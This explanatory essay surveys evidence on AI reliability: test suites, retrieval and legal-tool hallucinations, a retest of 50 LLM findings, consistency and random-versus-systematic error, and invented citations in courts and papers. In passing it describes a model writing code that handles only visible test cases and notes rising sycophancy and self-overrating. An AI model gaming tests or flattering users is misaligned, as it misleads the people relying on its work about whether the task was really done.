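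Running without a crash is weak evidence that a program is correct, so programmers write test suites, which compare the program's output with known answers. A suite covers only the cases that someone thought of. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year would pass a suite that tested only 2000, 2023 and 2024. It would still wrongly count 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. In the earlier formula, adding cases lowers *f*, the share of wrong programs that get through, but rarely brings it to zero.

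The source of the tests matters too. A model that gets the leap-year rule wrong may put the same mistake in both the program and its tests, so the program passes. Tests written by someone else can catch the mistake. They become less informative if the model has access to them, because it can then write code that handles the listed cases and little else. Keeping some tests hidden until the end guards against this.

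### Looking up the evidence

For questions of fact, many products use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, and the model answers from them. The passages supply facts the model never learned, and readers can check the answer against them. But retrieval is only a partial check, because the process doesn't reject an answer that the passages don't support.

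In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools searched large databases of real law but still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A real citation attached to a false claim can be harder to catch than the invented cases that have turned up in court filings, because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real case. The tools have changed since then, so the percentages describe only the versions tested.

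In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. A model might have to identify a compound from one passage and find one of its properties in another. The team set aside questions that the models could answer from memory, then compared two ways of supplying the evidence.

In one setup, the model received exactly the passages the question came from, which totalled only about 750 tokens even for a four-step question. In the other, the model searched in stages, using what it had found to choose what to look up next, until it judged that it had enough. The staged search did better across the models, by as much as 25.6 percentage points, even though it could miss passages that the first setup always supplied.

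Astaraki and colleagues found that models often failed to combine evidence even when the search had retrieved everything needed. These are errors of execution, so retrieving more documents will not fix them. Searching in stages probably helps because the model handles one step at a time, as it does when a long calculation is split up. The gains from searching in stages were largest for models without reasoning training, which fits this explanation.

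The staged method also had weaknesses. Some searches missed a fact, most often the last one in the chain. Others followed an irrelevant fact or stopped too early. Some newer models often skipped the search and did worse than their predecessors. Before relying on an answer, a reader should therefore check each link in the chain against its source, because a model can list real sources and still connect them incorrectly.

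### When nobody can say what is right

Some work has no verifier. A research proposal might take a year to carry out, and a failure could mean either that the idea was bad or that it was poorly executed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the judgment of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

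The researchers often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance. After discussion, it rose to 68% for the judgments they made with strong confidence. To get a usable benchmark, the team kept only confident judgments on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs, on which another researcher would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

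The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. There were so few pairs that the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this result is only just distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

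Models do much better at safety research when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks already measured these problems, so the agents could try a method, see its score and try another. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted.

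A judge as weak as the ones in the proposal test cannot support a loop like that. Suppose that 5% of proposals are worth pursuing and that a judge classifies good and bad ones correctly 60% of the time. About 93% of the proposals it accepts will be bad, only slightly less than the 95% among all proposals. At 77% accuracy, 85% of accepted proposals would still be bad, so a single human opinion is also a weak filter.

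## Do the failures fade as models improve?

Newer models make many kinds of mistakes less often, which leaves fewer for a weak check to miss. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models. By September 2026, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared and another 17 had become weaker.

### Fifty findings, tested again

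The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский in the TechInsider article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Queen and Zou gave the original prompts to 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in these models and fitted a trend line against release date. They then divided the line's value for September 30, 2026, by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone.

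A finding has expired if this value is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is measured as that percentage, the finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%. An "expired" failure can therefore still be common enough to matter, since a reference list with one invented entry in nine would be unacceptable. The newest models are well below that threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, puts the rate for the best current models at or near zero.

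| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, errors in arithmetic in other number bases, invented references, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, errors on questions that combine two facts, invented names of software packages, hallucinations in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and matters of judgment |
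| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring some numbers when asked for a random one, rating one's own writing too highly, praising whatever the user prefers |

Written working can prevent most of the exact-task failures in the first row. A model that spells out a word letter by letter can count the r's, and one that writes down each carry can add in base 8. Reasoning helps less with the reversal curse or niche subjects, where the network may be unable to recall the fact at all. Two-fact questions fit this pattern less well, because a model can write down the first fact before it looks for the second. The pattern is only suggestive, since a trend line shows that an effect shrank but not why.

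Губайловский reports that the findings that expired did so about 16 months after publication on average. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic only six weeks after researchers described the problem. The 16-month average understates how long failures last because it excludes findings that have not expired. A finding from December 2025, for example, counts only if it expired within ten months. About 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication, which is a better guide to how long a newly reported failure is likely to last.

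### What the retest can miss

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers have the strongest reasons to fix well-known failures. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry", for example, has appeared on the web so often that a model could answer it from memory. Less famous failures may have faded more slowly, so the 44% figure for these 50 findings may not hold for the whole literature.

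Using the original prompts makes the comparison fair, but it also keeps the difficulty at a level that suited older models. o1-preview did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the difference came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. The same could happen with letter counting. A model might count the letters of any English word correctly and still lose its place in a row of 300 identical characters, as Qwen3.5 did when copying one.

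A trend line also averages over very different models. The 20 models include small and large ones, and Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Anyone who uses a small model because it is cheap or can run on their own computer has to test that model.

The measured rate of invented references can depend heavily on which models are tested and what they are asked. *GhostCite* (February 2026) reports that all 13 models it tested invented references, at rates from 14% to 95%. The rate rose from 28% for works from 2000 to 99% for works from 2025. A model cannot recall a paper published after its training, so when asked for recent work without a web search, it has little choice but to invent a reference or decline. The 13 models are older than the two that did so well in the retest, but a harder request may also explain part of the difference.

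Most published studies are similarly out of date. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluate language models. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor was released. Slow peer review was not the main reason, because about 81% of the journal articles that were outdated at publication and had usable records were already outdated when the journal received them.

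Turner gives the example of an April 2026 article in PLOS One, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on long-answer questions. The study covered only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models do not always do better, as GPT-6 Astra's results on office tasks showed, so an old test's findings may still hold for current models, but they are weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

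### Do better models become more reliable?

A model can lose many of its well-known weaknesses and still handle the same request differently from one day to the next. Rabanser and colleagues, whose measure of brittleness appeared earlier, tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline-support tasks from τ-bench.

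Each model tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as the names of data fields. After each task, the model rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

Outcome consistency measures how consistently a model succeeds or fails at the same task. For each task, the team doubles the share of tries that succeeded, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages these values over all tasks. The score is 1 if each task's tries all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half of each task's tries succeed.

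By this measure, consistency was low in all 15 models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The models handled failing tools and renamed fields well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. The newest models handled rewording modestly better, and their confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. Recent models were better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse. Over the two years, the combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

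The newer models could still fail less often than the old ones despite these results, because the consistency formula counts success and failure alike. The table shows this for a model with the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of success on each try | Failures in 100 tries | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 90 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.64 |
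| 99% | 1 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues' measure gives a useless model a perfect score and gives no credit to a model whose accuracy improves from 10% to 90%. They intended this, because they wanted a measure that does not just repeat the accuracy score. For predicting how often an agent will fail, its success rate and the share of tasks it completes on every try are more useful.

The consistency score better indicates how people can use a model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

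Some apparent unreliability comes from faulty tests. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the team kept only 26. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy generally rose and the models' confidence looked better calibrated, because a model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the remaining tasks, the most common violation was still an error of exactness, charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the most recent models broke far fewer rules overall.

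### Systematic and random errors

When a model fails, trying again helps only if the error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic, meaning that the model makes the same mistake each time. They were interested in whether future AI would do harm by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically, but the method applies to any task with a known right answer. It splits the error into two parts,

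$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance measures how much single tries scatter around that average. The random share of the error is the variance divided by the total.

For programming, the team recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed. If an agent passes a given test with probability *p*, its expected error on that test is 1 − *p*. This error is the sum of a systematic part, (1 − *p*)², and a random part, *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose two agents each pass eight tests in ten on average. Agent A always fails the same two, and agent B has a 20% chance of failing each of the ten.

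| Agent | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Running agent B again will often turn a failure into a success. Agent A needs better information, a different method or more training.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. They ran each question at least 30 times. The random share of the error was larger on questions that the models reasoned about for longer.

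Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the result. To rule this out, the team compared longer and shorter attempts at each science question and programming task. The random share was much higher among the longer attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that something other than difficulty is involved, but it doesn't show the direction of cause. Longer reasoning may create more chances for error, or a model may write more after it has gone wrong.

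In the Qwen3 family, the random share of error fell as models got larger on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Total error fell on both. The random share can rise even when random and systematic error both fall. For example, if total error drops from 40% to 10% while the random share rises from 30% to 60%, random error falls from 12% to 6% and systematic error from 28% to 4%.

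Part of such a rise follows from how the random share is defined. For a single programming test that an agent passes with probability *p*, the random share is *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which equals *p*. If the agent improves from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten, the random share of its error rises from 50% to 90%, even though both the random and the non-random parts of the error have fallen. The definition cannot explain the effect of longer reasoning, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which should have lowered the share.

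A small test of a current model suggests that errors on short exam questions are mostly systematic. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 2,336 questions from science, general knowledge and mathematics tests, four times each. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first try, and it got roughly 97% of the questions either always right or always wrong. Because only 3% had mixed results, at least two thirds of the errors came from questions that the model missed all four times. Some of those may have a wrong answer key.

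The office tasks described at the start show the opposite, since Claude Opus 5 solved many of them on some tries and failed them on others. The two tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but they fit the finding that randomness matters more as tasks get longer. Retries and votes should therefore help most with long tasks, if someone can recognize a good result.

### Invented references in courts and reports

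The best models in the retest have almost stopped inventing references, but judges keep finding them in filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about invented references. It includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It is not meant to track every fake citation in court filings.

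At the end of May 2025, the database held 129 cases from 12 countries, more than 30 of them added that month, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. An April 2026 version of the page gives Charlotin's count as 1,352. The company blog Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database therefore grew by about 140 cases a month between April and October, more than four times the rate of May 2025.

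Lawyers caught citing fake cases do not always check their work better afterwards. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited cases that did not exist and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. Courts have begun to require checking in their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a rule change requiring verification that the authorities a filing relies on "exist and are accurately cited".

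Consulting firms have had the same trouble. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported that a KPMG publication about AI was full of AI hallucinations. Deloitte had already refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists such refunds among the consequences of AI errors, along with hours of checking and redoing work. It also describes a failure that begins outside the model, when a file upload fails without warning and the assistant writes a confident analysis of a document it never received.

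### How incidents can rise while error rates fall

These incidents don't show how often AI makes things up, because nobody knows how many court filings contain citations suggested by a model. If that number grew fivefold while new cases in the database grew a little over fourfold, the share of those filings with invented citations fell. The database also depends on what courts notice. Once lawyers know that an opponent's citations may be invented, they have a reason to check each one, so they find more of the existing errors. Rulings also come months after the filings, which may have relied on models that were already old.

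The number of errors that reach the public equals the number of times people use models, multiplied by the models' error rate and the share of errors that checkers miss. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for references that models supply to writers.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| References supplied by models | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Share that are invented | 5% | 0.5% |
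| Invented references | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that writers fail to catch | 50% | 80% |
| Invented references that get through | 25,000 | 80,000 |

The models in this example have become ten times as accurate, but people use them twenty times as much, so the number of invented references doubles. People also check less carefully, so the number they miss more than triples. Each writer is still better off than before, because any given reference is less likely to be false.

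The scientific literature is one of the few places where researchers can measure a hallucination rate. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched two large databases for each title, removed references to non-academic sources, and looked up those still unmatched in Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used the unmatched share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

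That excess grew from 2023 on, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, it had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, a server for physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in these collections contain 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend continued through the end of the year. The invented references were spread over many papers and usually made up a small part of each reference list, which suggests that writers accepted references from a model without looking up each one.

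The rate rose as well as the number. But the rate is a share of all references in papers, not of those that models suggested, so it can rise simply because more writers ask models for references. Suppose models supplied 2% of references and invented 25% of those, and writers missed 78% of the inventions. The rate would be 0.39%. If models supplied 40% of references and invented 2.5% of those, and writers missed the same share, the rate would double to 0.78%, even though the models had improved tenfold. The audit ends in August 2025, before the newest models in the retest came out, so it cannot show whether their progress has reached published papers.

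Some of the continuing errors could come from people still using old models, but probably not among software developers. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, showing that most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. But Vercel's customers are not typical users of AI. A lawyer who uses a free chatbot gets whatever model its provider chooses. A new model can also be a small, cheap one that hallucinates more than last year's best model.

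The evidence is clearer that checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a biology server, to journal publication. About 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review. These figures do not show whether checks have become weaker over time.

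Asking another model to check the references may not help. In *GhostCite*, models judged whether references were real with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than tossing a coin. An ordinary database search does much better. Zhao and colleagues' first search matched 95% of titles without human help, and a writer who ran the same search would have only a few references left to look up by hand. The search confirms only that a work exists, so the writer still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.
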